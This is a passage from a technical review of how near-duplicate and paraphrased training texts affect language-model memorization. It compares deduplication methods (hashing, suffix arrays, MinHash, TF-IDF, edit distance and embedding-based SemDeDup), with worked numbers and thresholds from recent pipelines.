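| One exact copy | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Original and nine versions with 10% of tokens replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.175 | 0.308 |

The altered versions improved the score a bit over 40% as much as nine more exact copies did. This is compatible with a ρ of about 0.65 if reproduction rises faster than the number of copies, as it did in Kandpal and colleagues' data. However, all the scores are low. After one epoch, neither model came close to reproducing most of the canaries, even with ten exact copies.

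### Shared wording or shared meaning

A near-duplicate usually shares both wording and meaning with the original, so the experiments described so far do not show which of the two matters. Shilov and colleagues tried to separate them and concluded that memorization is "predominantly syntactic rather than semantic", meaning that it depends mainly on shared tokens.

First, they compared plausible replacement tokens with random ones. With 10 tokens replaced in GPT-Neo 1.3B's canaries, ρ was 0.65 for plausible tokens and 0.54 for random ones. With 15 plausible replacements, ρ fell to 0.52, so using plausible tokens instead of random ones raised ρ slightly less than keeping five more of the original tokens did. This is an imperfect test of meaning because the plausible tokens came from a model that predicts which words fit a gap, and a word can fit while changing the meaning, as "six" does in place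 of "five".

Paraphrases are a more direct test. The researchers had three models reword the canaries and counted how many runs of four consecutive tokens each paraphrase shared with the original:

| Paraphrasing model | Shared four-token runs, on average | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original contributed more. A straight line fitted to these points would put ρ at about 0.06 for a paraphrase with no shared four-token runs, but three points are too few to rely on, and the paraphrases may have differed in other ways. Replacing 15 tokens at random, which badly distorts the meaning, gave a ρ of 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases.

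The researchers also generated canaries at a sampling temperature of 5, which produces near-nonsense. Replacing tokens in these canaries had much the same effect as in ordinary text. Since the canaries had hardly any meaning to share, shared tokens must have been enough to produce the effect.

Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were small and that they continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch. Larger models might depend less on wording. Their data provide slight evidence of this, since near-duplicates had somewhat higher values of ρ in GPT-Neo 125M than in the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter versions, which had similar values.

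Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, present evidence that meaning becomes more important as models improve. They altered each of 1,000 educational web pages in several ways: changing or deleting 5% of its characters or words, capitalising every other letter, or translating it into Chinese, French or German. For a range of models, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradient of each page and that of its altered version. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

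In weaker models, the gradients of several altered versions were no more similar to those of their originals than the gradients of two unrelated English pages were to each other. A text's language or capitalisation affected its gradient more than its content did. In more capable models, the gradients of an original and its altered version were consistently more alike than those of unrelated pages. This gap grew during training and appeared earlier in larger models.

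Kazdan and colleagues describe a gradient as the sum of three parts. One is common to all texts, another is common to all texts with the same meaning, and the last is specific to the wording. After setting aside the first, let m be the share of the remaining variation that comes from meaning. If the parts specific to wording are unrelated to one another, the cosine similarity between two texts with the same meaning is roughly m, and their experiments suggest that m rises with capability. From this they derive how many independent texts a corpus is worth. For n texts that express K equally common meanings, the number is about

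n / (1 + m(n − 1)/K)

A hypothetical corpus of 1,000 texts with 100 different meanings is equivalent to about 500 independent texts at m = 0.1, but only about 167 at m = 0.5. Because m is higher for more capable models, the same corpus is more repetitive for them.

The researchers conclude that semantic duplicates act increasingly like exact ones, but their measurements support a weaker claim, because a translation can be reliably closer to its original than an unrelated page is and still have a cosine similarity far below the 1 of an exact copy. They also lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they trained models on exact repeats instead. They measured the loss on new text, not how much training text the models reproduced.

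The two papers are compatible because a model can learn what a text means without learning its exact words. For example, a vaccine storage instruction might say "Freezing ruins it, so leave a gap between the vials and the cooling plate", and a paraphrase might say "Frost spoils it, so leave space between the vials and the cooling plate." Training on the paraphrase could make a capable model more likely to predict that cold will damage the vaccine. It would not teach the model to choose "ruins" over "spoils", and may make it more likely to choose "spoils". To reproduce a passage word for word, the model has to get every one of these choices right. Suppose the meaning of a 50-token passage makes 30 tokens certain, and each of the other 20 has a probability of 0.3. The probability of the exact passage would be 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion, even though the model had learned the content well.

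Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that models can learn content from varied wording. They trained more Hubble models on different paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies. The models could still supply personal details when prompted. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying these details from a person's name alone than the one trained on exact copies. However, the model trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the original questions.

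### What this predicts for deletion

A text and nine near-duplicates, each with a tenth of its tokens changed, are equivalent to 6.4 to 6.9 exact copies of the text. Deleting only exact duplicates would leave all ten, while deleting texts with similar wording would leave one. If reuse rises more than proportionally with the number of copies in fine-tuning too, deleting by similar wording should reduce verbatim reuse of that text by more than a factor of six.

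If the other nine texts are paraphrases, the set is equivalent to only 2.2 to 4.1 copies before any deletion, and much of that seems to come from wording the texts still share. Once texts with similar wording are gone, deleting those with similar meaning should therefore do little more to prevent verbatim reuse. It is more likely to reduce idea reuse, particularly in more capable models, but this prediction is less certain because none of these experiments counted condensed or expanded ideas in a model's output. Paraphrase reuse is even harder to predict because a reworded sentence may depend on both the wording and the content of its source.

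Deleting similar examples also cannot remove the repetition that comes from training for several epochs. In an eight-epoch run, the model still trains eight times on a text that appears once in the data. Deleting that text's near-duplicates removes their contribution in every epoch, but the model may still memorize the remaining copy.

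## Finding examples that share wording

Common methods for finding near-duplicates tolerate very different amounts of change. For example, a copy of a 100-token passage might differ from the original only at tokens 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. For simplicity, this example treats each token as a word and assumes that no phrase occurs twice in the passage. Shilov and colleagues found that a copy with five of its 100 tokens replaced adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so a filter meant to prevent reuse should catch this one, but most standard filters miss it.

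### Hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never share one. To remove duplicates, a program computes a code for each text, groups the texts whose codes match and keeps one from each group. Hashing takes little compute even for billions of documents because the program reads the data only once.

Changing a single character produces an unrelated code, so programs usually normalise the text first, for example by making it lowercase and removing extra spaces. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also replace dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders, so "Open until 5 on 12 May" and "Open until 6 on 19 May" get the same code. They leave computer code unchanged because a different number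 there can matter.

Wang and colleagues hash lines and sentences instead of whole documents, which catches a sentence that recurs in otherwise different texts. This method misses a repeated passage that starts or ends in the middle of a segment. It also misses the example pair, unless all five replaced tokens are numbers, in which case normalisation makes the two texts identical. If the passage consists of five 20-token sentences, each contains one replaced token, so none of the codes match.

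The repetition a program finds in fine-tuning data also depends on which parts of each example it hashes. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing such data, hashes each instruction together with its answer (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). If the same answer appears under 20 different instructions, the 20 hashes all differ, although the model trains on the answer 20 times. Hashing the answers separately would find the repetition.

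Exact matching misses many duplicates in conversational data. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared it with MinHash, a method for finding near-duplicates, on 13,197 real chatbot prompts, without normalising them. MinHash found more than five times as many duplicates.

### Suffix arrays

Two documents can share a long passage and differ everywhere else. Katherine Lee and colleagues search for such passages with a suffix array. Their program joins all the documents into one long sequence. A suffix is the part of the sequence from a given position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The string "ana" occurs twice, so it begins two suffixes, and sorting puts them next to each other. The program can therefore find every repeated passage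 of at least 50 tokens by comparing the beginnings of neighbouring suffixes.

Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the corpus. On one machine with 96 processor cores, Lee and colleagues processed 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia text in 2.3 minutes. They built the array for the 350 gigabytes of C4 in under 12 hours, but it took up 1.5 terabytes.

To make the search manageable, teams with very large corpora split them into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a search of 9.8 billion documents in 56 shards. If documents are distributed at random, two copies of a passage have a 1 in 56 chance of landing in the same shard. The program never compares copies in different shards. A fine-tuning set is small enough for a single array, which avoids this problem.

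Lee and colleagues set the 50-token minimum cautiously. They found that repeated strings of fewer than 10 tokens were common, inspected matches of 25 tokens, saw no false positives and doubled the number. They chose the minimum to be confident that matches were real copies, not because of how much repetition a model needs to memorize a text. The minimum also means that the search misses even complete copies of short texts. In one of their datasets, which consists of single sentences from news commentary, 90% of the texts had fewer than 50 tokens. A fine-tuning set of short questions and answers would have the same problem.

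In the example pair, the longest shared run is the 19 tokens between two replacements, far below the minimum. Replacing one token in a 100-token passage always leaves a shared run of at least 50 tokens, but replacing two can shorten the longest run to 33. *Olmo 3* uses a looser version that also deletes short unique fragments between repeated passages, but it still requires long exact repeats, and this pair has none.

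### MinHash

MinHash is a method for finding texts that share many n-grams, wherever in the text these occur. The measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The example passage and its copy each contain 96 five-token n-grams. Each of the five replaced tokens changes five of these, so the two texts share 96 − 25 = 71. Together they contain 96 + 96 − 71 = 121 distinct n-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 71/121, or about 0.59. Lee and colleagues require 0.8, so they would miss this pair.

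Calculating this for every pair in a large corpus would take far too long. MinHash avoids most of the work by first reducing each text to a short signature. A hash function gives every n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each text. Each of the 121 runs in the example is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts keep the same number if that run is one of the 71 they share, and different numbers if only one text contains it. The probability that the numbers agree is therefore 71/121, which is the Jaccard similarity. An appendix to *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark for software verification, explains the method in a similar way.

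The program repeats this with k different hash functions, which gives each text a signature of k numbers. The share of numbers that match between two texts' signatures estimates their Jaccard similarity s, with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/k). With 64 functions and a similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.05, which is too imprecise to tell 0.75 from 0.8. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web pages, uses signatures of this length, so its pipeline calculates the exact Jaccard similarity before deleting anything.

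Comparing all the signatures would still mean checking every pair of texts. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by dividing each signature into b bands of r numbers and comparing two texts only if at least one whole band matches. The probability of a comparison follows in four steps:

- One number agrees with probability s.
- All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r.
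- All b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- The program therefore compares the pair with probability **1 − (1 − s^r)^b**.

(Some papers use the letters b and r the other way round.)

If s is 0.8 and r is 20, a given band matches with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. The program then compares the pair about 21% of the time with 20 bands and more than 99% of the time with 450. *ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) used 20 bands of 20 to prepare a corpus of manufacturing texts, and Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20. The pre-training corpora *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) and *FineWeb2* (2025) use settings in between. The table applies the formula to each setting.

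| Pipeline | Bands (b) | Numbers per band (r) | Compared at s = 0.59 | At s = 0.8 | At s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armingaud and Besançon | 20 | 20 | 0.05% | 21% | 93% |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 20 | 13 | 2% | 68% | 99.7% |
| *FineWeb2* | 14 | 8 | 18% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Katherine Lee and colleagues | 450 | 20 | 1% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 16 | 4 | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

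Longer bands make a chance match less likely, and more bands give similar texts more opportunities to match. The *SomaliWeb* setting seems best in the table and needs only 64 hash functions, compared with 9,000 for Lee and colleagues. However, about 2.5% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.2 also become candidates, and the program has to check and reject them all. That is acceptable for a million documents but would take a great deal of computation for billions. With Lee and colleagues' 450 bands of 20, such pairs almost never become candidates, and processing C4 still took only about 41.5 kilowatt-hours.

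#### The choice of n-gram

The same pair of examples can have very different Jaccard similarities depending on the n-grams used, so a threshold of 0.8 can be strict for one choice of n-grams and loose for another. Longer n-grams are more sensitive to changes, because each replaced token alters more of them. Some pipelines use runs of characters instead of words. For fine-tuning examples, CuratorKIT uses runs of three characters and a default threshold of 0.85. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection, describes runs of seven characters and a threshold of 0.95 for the training tasks used after pre-training.

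The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the example pair under each rule. The character figures are approximations based on the assumption that every word has four letters, all of which change when the word is replaced.

| n-gram | Jaccard similarity | Threshold | Where the rule comes from | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tokens | 0.19 | 0.8 | SlimPajama, a pre-training corpus | No |
| 5 tokens | 0.59 | 0.8 | Katherine Lee and colleagues | No |
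| 3 tokens | 0.73 | 0.8 | *SomaliWeb v1* | No |
| 7 characters | 0.82 | 0.95 | *Beam Model Technical Report* | No |
| 3 characters | 0.89 | 0.85 | CuratorKIT | Yes |

Under the same assumptions, the rule for Beam allows only one replaced word in 100. Each replaced word has an even larger effect in short texts. Replacing one word in the middle of a 20-word answer lowers the Jaccard similarity between the five-word runs of the original and edited versions to 0.52.

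#### What MinHash misses and what it wrongly removes

MinHash also misses a shared passage inside longer documents. If two 1,000-token documents share one 200-token passage, their Jaccard similarity for five-token runs is only about 0.11. A suffix array would find the passage. For this reason, *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a pre-training corpus, applies a suffix array to data that another team had already deduplicated with MinHash. It also mentions documents assembled from passages of several others. Such a document may not closely resemble any one of its sources.

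The opposite error is to delete texts that share a template but differ in meaning. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for fine-tuning image generators, avoids MinHash because many of its prompts follow the same sentence pattern and differ in one important detail. Deleting such texts loses content but may still reduce reuse, since models memorize a template's shared wording even when the details differ.

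### TF-IDF cosine similarity

TF-IDF turns each text into a long list of numbers, one for every word in the corpus's vocabulary. In the usual version, the number for word w in text d is

tf(w, d) · log(N / df(w))

where tf is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the corpus, and df is how many of them contain the word. A word that appears in every text gets a weight of zero, and rare words get the highest weights. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists by multiplying their entries word by word, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no weighted words in common.

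TF-IDF ignores word order, so "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" have a similarity of exactly 1. It also ignores meaning, because every word has its own entry and it treats "closes" and "shuts" as unrelated. "The clinic closes at five on Fridays" and "On Friday the surgery shuts its doors at 5 pm" mean the same thing, but their similarity is close to zero because they share only "the", "at" and "on", which carry little weight in most corpora.

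The example pair has a TF-IDF similarity of 0.95 if all the words have equal weight. The similarity falls to 0.68 if the five replaced words and their replacements are rare names that weigh three times as much as the other words. Both values are above the threshold in *STAR-1* (2025), which removed texts with a similarity above 0.6 when building a safety fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples.

A low similarity threshold catches more edited copies but also more texts that merely share a subject. Two independent articles about the same vaccine repeat the same rare terms and can score as highly similar without sharing a sentence. This matters for the 2023 study by Jooyoung Lee and colleagues, which used TF-IDF to filter Cord-19, a collection of papers on related diseases. TF-IDF weights also depend on the corpus. "Vaccine" gets a high weight in general web text, where it is rare, but a low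 one in a collection about vaccination, so the same two texts can exceed the threshold in one corpus and not in another.

Unlike MinHash, the basic method has no built-in way to skip unrelated pairs, but each comparison is quick because the program only has to multiply the entries for words that both texts contain.

### Edit distance

Edit distance stays low when a copy has a few scattered changes, but it still depends on word order. The example copy needs five substitutions, so its Levenshtein distance from the original is 5. Lee and colleagues convert this distance into a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. The pair has an edit similarity of 0.95, well above their threshold of 0.8.

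To find the distance, the program fills in a table with a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that turns the first text, up to that row, into the second text, up to that column. The program computes each cell from three neighbouring cells it has already filled in, which correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The table has 10,000 cells for two 100-token texts and a million for two 1,000-token texts.

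Large pipelines therefore use edit distance only as a last check. For its pre-training data, the Beam team first removes exact copies by hashing, then finds candidate pairs with MinHash and compares them by edit distance. It skips the last step for some very long documents and very repetitive groups. Lee and colleagues also check the Jaccard similarity before calculating the edit distance. The example pair would not reach the edit distance check in their pipeline, because its Jaccard similarity of 0.59 is too low.

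Edit distance handles moved text badly. If someone swaps the two halves of a 100-token passage, turning one version into the other takes about 100 edits, and the edit similarity falls to zero. A suffix array would find both 50-token halves. Edit distance between whole documents also fails to detect a short text inside a long one, since every extra token counts as an insertion.

Shilov and colleagues tested which measures best track memorization, using their altered canaries, for which they already knew how much each kind of alteration reduced it. Levenshtein distance and two close variants matched the results well for replaced, inserted and shuffled tokens. Measures that ignore order gave every shuffled canary the same score as an exact copy, although shuffling greatly reduces memorization. The Jaccard similarity of 13-token runs was close to zero even for versions that strongly increased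 memorization. These results support edit distance over the overlap measures for preventing verbatim reuse, at least for passages of similar length.

### Near-duplicates left in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues used edit distance to count the near-duplicates that ordinary deduplication left behind in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed 49.6% of the original data by dropping documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 for 13-token runs.

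The researchers first built a suffix array to count repeated sequences of 100 tokens. More than 700,000 sequences occurred at least 1,000 times, despite the deduplication. From those with almost exactly 1,000 copies, they chose 100 at random, leaving out sequences that mostly repeated the same few tokens. They then moved a 100-token window through the first 5% of the corpus, one token at a time, and looked for near-duplicates of the chosen sequences. To save time, they calculated the edit distance only where the window shared at least 50 tokens with a chosen sequence. The search still took 96 hours on 80 processors. They scaled up the counts to estimate totals for the whole corpus, which is reasonable because the documents were in random order.

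| Maximum edit distance, in tokens | Approximate number of copies per sequence, including exact ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 |
| 14 | 5,000 |
| 24 | 10,000 |
| 50 | more than 25,000 |

A filter that removed only exact copies would miss three quarters of the texts within a distance of 10. The researchers estimated that if the developers had removed near-duplicates that share a 50-token run with the chosen sequence, about 2,500 per sequence would remain within a distance of 20, and about 6,000 within a distance of 30. Many of these would still contribute to memorization. When the researchers trained a model on real near-duplicates at distances of 21 to 30, each one contributed about two thirds as much as an exact copy.

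Some of the near-duplicates come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Others are nearly identical excerpts from books, or software licences with slightly different formatting.

These counts come from sequences the researchers chose because they were repeated frequently, and they did not expect a random passage to have many near-duplicates. For a broader measurement, Wang and colleagues deduplicated a web corpus with MinHash, split the remaining text into lines, replaced numbers with placeholders, and counted how often each line occurred. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text by length, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1%. Ordinary web text therefore still contains much repetition after deduplication, although this method counts only lines that are identical apart from their numbers.

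### Comparing every pair

Developers of pre-training corpora accept these gaps because comparing every pair of texts would take too much computation. A corpus of N texts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so one with ten times as many texts has about 100 times as many pairs. Fine-tuning sets are often small enough that every pair can be compared. Slack and Al Moubayed, for example, used at most 5,000 examples per dataset. However, *INFUSER* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuning data for a version of Olmo 3 contains 2,152,112 examples. The times below assume one processor core making a million simple comparisons per second.

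| Data | Texts | Pairs | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning set | 5,000 | 12.5 million | 12 seconds |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | 2.15 million | 2.3 trillion | 27 days |
| Olmo 3 pre-training documents before the suffix array search | 9.8 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 million years |

Edit distance takes longer to compute. Comparing two 500-token texts requires filling 250,000 table cells, so a core that fills a billion cells per second can compare 4,000 pairs per second. Comparing all the pairs in the 5,000-example set would take about 52 minutes, which is short enough to skip MinHash and avoid the pairs it misses. Two million examples would take more than 15 years on one core, so practitioners would first have to exclude most pairs with a faster test, as Shilov and colleagues did by requiring 50 shared tokens. Searching for edited passages inside longer documents takes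 much more computation, because the program has to compare many overlapping windows instead of whole texts.

The share of similar pairs can understate how repetitive a dataset is. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the results of fine-tuning, uses the proportion of all pairs whose Jaccard similarity reaches a threshold such as 0.9. If 5,000 examples consist of 500 groups of ten near-duplicates, every example has nine others like it, but only 0.18% of the pairs are similar. The share of examples with at least one near-duplicate, which is 100% here, shows the repetition more clearly.

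## Finding examples that share meaning

"The clinic closes at five on Fridays" and "On Friday the surgery shuts its doors at 5 pm" give the same information, but measures of shared wording give them low similarity scores. To find such pairs, practitioners use a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then delete texts whose embeddings are too close together. This finds many duplicates that wording filters miss, but it also flags texts that only share a subject.

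### How a model turns text into an embedding

Unlike the numbers in a TF-IDF list, those in an embedding do not stand for particular words. For each token, a language model computes a vector that depends on the surrounding tokens. The program then combines these vectors into one for the whole text, usually by averaging them or taking the last one. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers for a text of any length. The program compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, as with TF-IDF.

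Developers train these encoders on pairs of related texts, such as two versions of the same question, so that paired texts get similar vectors and unrelated texts get dissimilar ones. Many of the pairs consist of a question and its answer, or a title and its article, so a high similarity can mean that two texts are related without saying the same thing.

### SemDeDup

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, described a procedure that several later pipelines use. Their aim was to train models faster on less data, and they tested it on captioned images and on the web corpus C4. For text, it works as follows:

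1. Compute an embedding for every document. For C4, the researchers used the last token's vector from a language model with 125 million parameters.
2. Sort the embeddings into k clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The researchers used 11,000 clusters for C4.
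3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95.
5. From each group of duplicates, keep the document least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

Clustering makes the method practical for large corpora. Comparing every pair among n documents takes about n² calculations. Comparing documents only within k clusters of equal size takes about (n/k)² calculations per cluster, or n²/k in total. For 440 million images in 50,000 clusters, Abbas and colleagues estimate that this reduces the calculations by a factor of about 40,000.

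The program misses duplicates that land in different clusters. If embeddings are directions on a flat sheet, with cluster centres at 0° and 60°, the boundary is at 30°. The program never compares texts at 29° and 31°, whose cosine similarity is 0.999, but it does compare texts at 1° and 29°, whose similarity is only 0.88. Using fewer clusters makes such misses rarer but requires more comparisons. *Fine-T2I*, which had 44.8 million prompts for image generators, first removed duplicates within each of 128 groups and then ran a second pass across the groups.

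Most fine-tuning sets don't need clusters. Comparing two embeddings of 384 numbers takes 384 multiplications, so a laptop can compare all 12.5 million pairs in a set of 5,000 examples within seconds. A graphics processor doing 10 trillion multiplications per second would need about a minute and a half to compare every pair among the 2.15 million examples in Olmo 3's instruction data, plus the time to move the data. Computing the embeddings takes longer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) needed about two days on eight processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text with an 8-billion-parameter model for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. At that rate, embedding the 3 gigabytes of Olmo 3 instruction data would take about half an hour.

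Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold ε to reach a desired dataset size, rather than by judging where two texts stop meaning the same thing. They tried two values on a tenth of the clusters, measured how much data each would leave, and interpolated. At strict settings, the deleted C4 documents were mostly templated pages that differed in a name or a place. At looser settings, the method also deleted different advertisements for Nike shoes. The researchers call such texts semantically redundant, like photographs of two golden retrievers in different parks.

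### Long texts

Encoders accept only a limited number of tokens, so Armingaud and Besançon cut longer manufacturing texts into chunks of 512 tokens, embedded each chunk and averaged the results. Averaging can hide a copied passage. If two documents of ten chunks share one identical chunk, and every other pair of chunks has a similarity of 0, the two averages have a similarity of only 0.1.

In a specialised corpus, averaging can also cause the opposite error, because it cancels out what is particular to each chunk and leaves the common subject. If any two chunks have similarity s, whether or not they come from the same document, the averages of two documents with m chunks each have a similarity of

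m · s / (1 + (m − 1) · s)

With s = 0.5 and m = 10, the cosine similarity is 0.91, although neither document copies from the other. Armingaud and Besançon's threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.85, so a filter like theirs would treat the pair as duplicates.

Comparing chunks separately avoids both problems. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. This method requires more comparisons, and the practitioner must then decide whether to delete only the matching chunk or the whole document.

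### Prompts and responses

An instruction-tuning example has a prompt and a response, and the program can embed either or both. Fine-T2I's filter uses only the prompts. CuratorKIT, the data preparation library by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, uses different fields for different types of task. Spiesberger and colleagues joined each test question to its answer before comparing it with instruction data, so that the test and instruction examples had the same format.

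Developers often calculate the training loss only on the response, as Spiesberger and colleagues did. The model is then not directly trained to produce the prompt, so repeated responses should matter more for reuse than repeated prompts. A filter that embeds only prompts would miss repeated responses when the questions differ. It could also delete good examples whose prompts all say "Summarise the following notes" if the notes are in a separate field. Embedding prompt and response together does not fully solve this, because a long prompt can outweigh a short answer. Comparing responses separately makes more sense for reducing reuse, although none of these pipelines does so.

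### Thresholds in recent pipelines

Recent pipelines use quite different thresholds. The table lists them as cosine similarities, with distances converted by subtracting them from 1. The first row is an example from the documentation of NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's data preparation software. The last row is from *DECOMPOSERL*, in which Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to check factual claims.

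| Pipeline | Texts compared | Embedding model | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's example | General documents | embeddinggemma-300m | 0.93 |
| Armingaud and Besançon | Web pages about manufacturing | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.85 |
| *Fine-T2I* | Prompts for image generators | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 |
| Roy Dipta and colleagues | Factual claims | text-embedding-3-large | 0.70 |

Armingaud and Besançon ran MinHash before comparing embeddings, and the two steps together removed about 80% of their documents. Fine-T2I's filter removed 88% of the prompts without MinHash. Roy Dipta and colleagues first removed claims with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. They then went through the remaining claims in order, keeping the first and deleting later ones whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.70.

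These thresholds can't be compared directly across embedding models, because each model spreads its similarity scores differently. Suppose one model gives unrelated texts a similarity of about 0.1 and paraphrases about 0.8, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.85 would miss most paraphrases with the first model. With the second, it would catch them but might also delete many texts that only share a subject. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, compared four models while preparing a web corpus and found that the same threshold meant very different degrees of similarity in each. One model, jina-v3, gave high scores to texts that only began alike, and over 40% of its matches in the high-similarity bands were false.

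Developers nevertheless reuse thresholds. NVIDIA replaced the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 model used in an earlier version of its example but kept the distance threshold of 0.07. Roy Dipta and colleagues attribute their threshold of 0.70 to earlier work on large training corpora. One of the two papers they cite is the deduplication study by Katherine Lee and colleagues, which applies thresholds of 0.8 to shared n-grams and edit distance. Thresholds for those measures give no basis for choosing a cosine threshold for embeddings.

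The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Roy Dipta and colleagues used a threshold of 0.90 with the same model to remove training claims that resembled test claims. They deleted similar claims within the training set more aggressively because they wanted varied training data.

### How often similar embeddings mean the same thing

Judging a sample of pairs in each band of similarity is one way to check a threshold. Spiesberger and colleagues did this on a large scale while investigating whether training data contains disguised versions of test questions. They embedded all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pre-training data, then searched for duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python tasks) and CodeForces (harder competition problems).

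For each test problem and each of five training datasets, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings and drew 100 at random. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each was a semantic duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash accepted. To test Flash, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. Flash recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.

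Fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8, where there were fewer pairs and the estimates were less certain. So even a strict filter at 0.8 would delete many texts that are not duplicates. The researchers suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, in the middle of the steep rise. That may suit a search whose results a judge will check, but it would be risky for automatic deletion.

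Embeddings found duplicates that filters that compare wording missed. MinHash combined with a search for shared 13-grams would have removed 0.09% of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates and none of the MBPP ones. All the filters the researchers tried would together have removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

The study's definition of a semantic duplicate is much broader than "the same thing in largely different words". It includes any training problem whose solution would also solve the test problem. For example, one MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any part of a binary string. The researchers count a training task about finding the consecutive numbers with the largest sum as its duplicate, because the same algorithm solves both. A model that learned this algorithm would not be repeating the training text. The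 researchers sorted 2,350 confirmed duplicates by type:

| Relation between the two problems | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Other, such as a translation or a more general problem | 11.5% | 35.6% |

The share of true paraphrases above a similarity of 0.8 is therefore probably lower than 60% to 85%. How much lower is unclear, because the types may be unevenly distributed across the bands.

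By this broad definition, semantic duplicates are common. Every MBPP problem had at least one among its 100 closest matches in each dataset, and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one among their closest matches. About 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP problem were duplicates of it, so the researchers estimate that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They searched for duplicates of test problems, not for groups of similar examples within the training data. But training examples that state the same simple task in different words also duplicate one another, so the data must contain such groups.

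Li and colleagues found far more false matches, even at higher similarities. They had GPT-4o judge pairs from their web corpus, with similarity apparently measured by embeddinggemma-300m, the model they chose for production. False matches made up 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99, 54.5% of those between 0.95 and 0.96, and 85% of those between 0.90 and 0.92. The results differ partly because the two studies used different models, texts and definitions. Li and colleagues had also already removed texts with similar wording, including many of the easiest true duplicates.

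To reduce false matches, Li and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a points system. A match scores 8 points if the similarity is at least 0.99, and fewer at lower similarities, down to 2 points between 0.90 and 0.92. The program deletes a document only if its matches add up to about 10 points. This lowered the share of false matches in the top band to 28%. One match can't reach that total, so if a document has only one paraphrase in the corpus, both stay. The system suits web data with large clusters of similar pages better than a small fine-tuning set in which duplicates often come in pairs.

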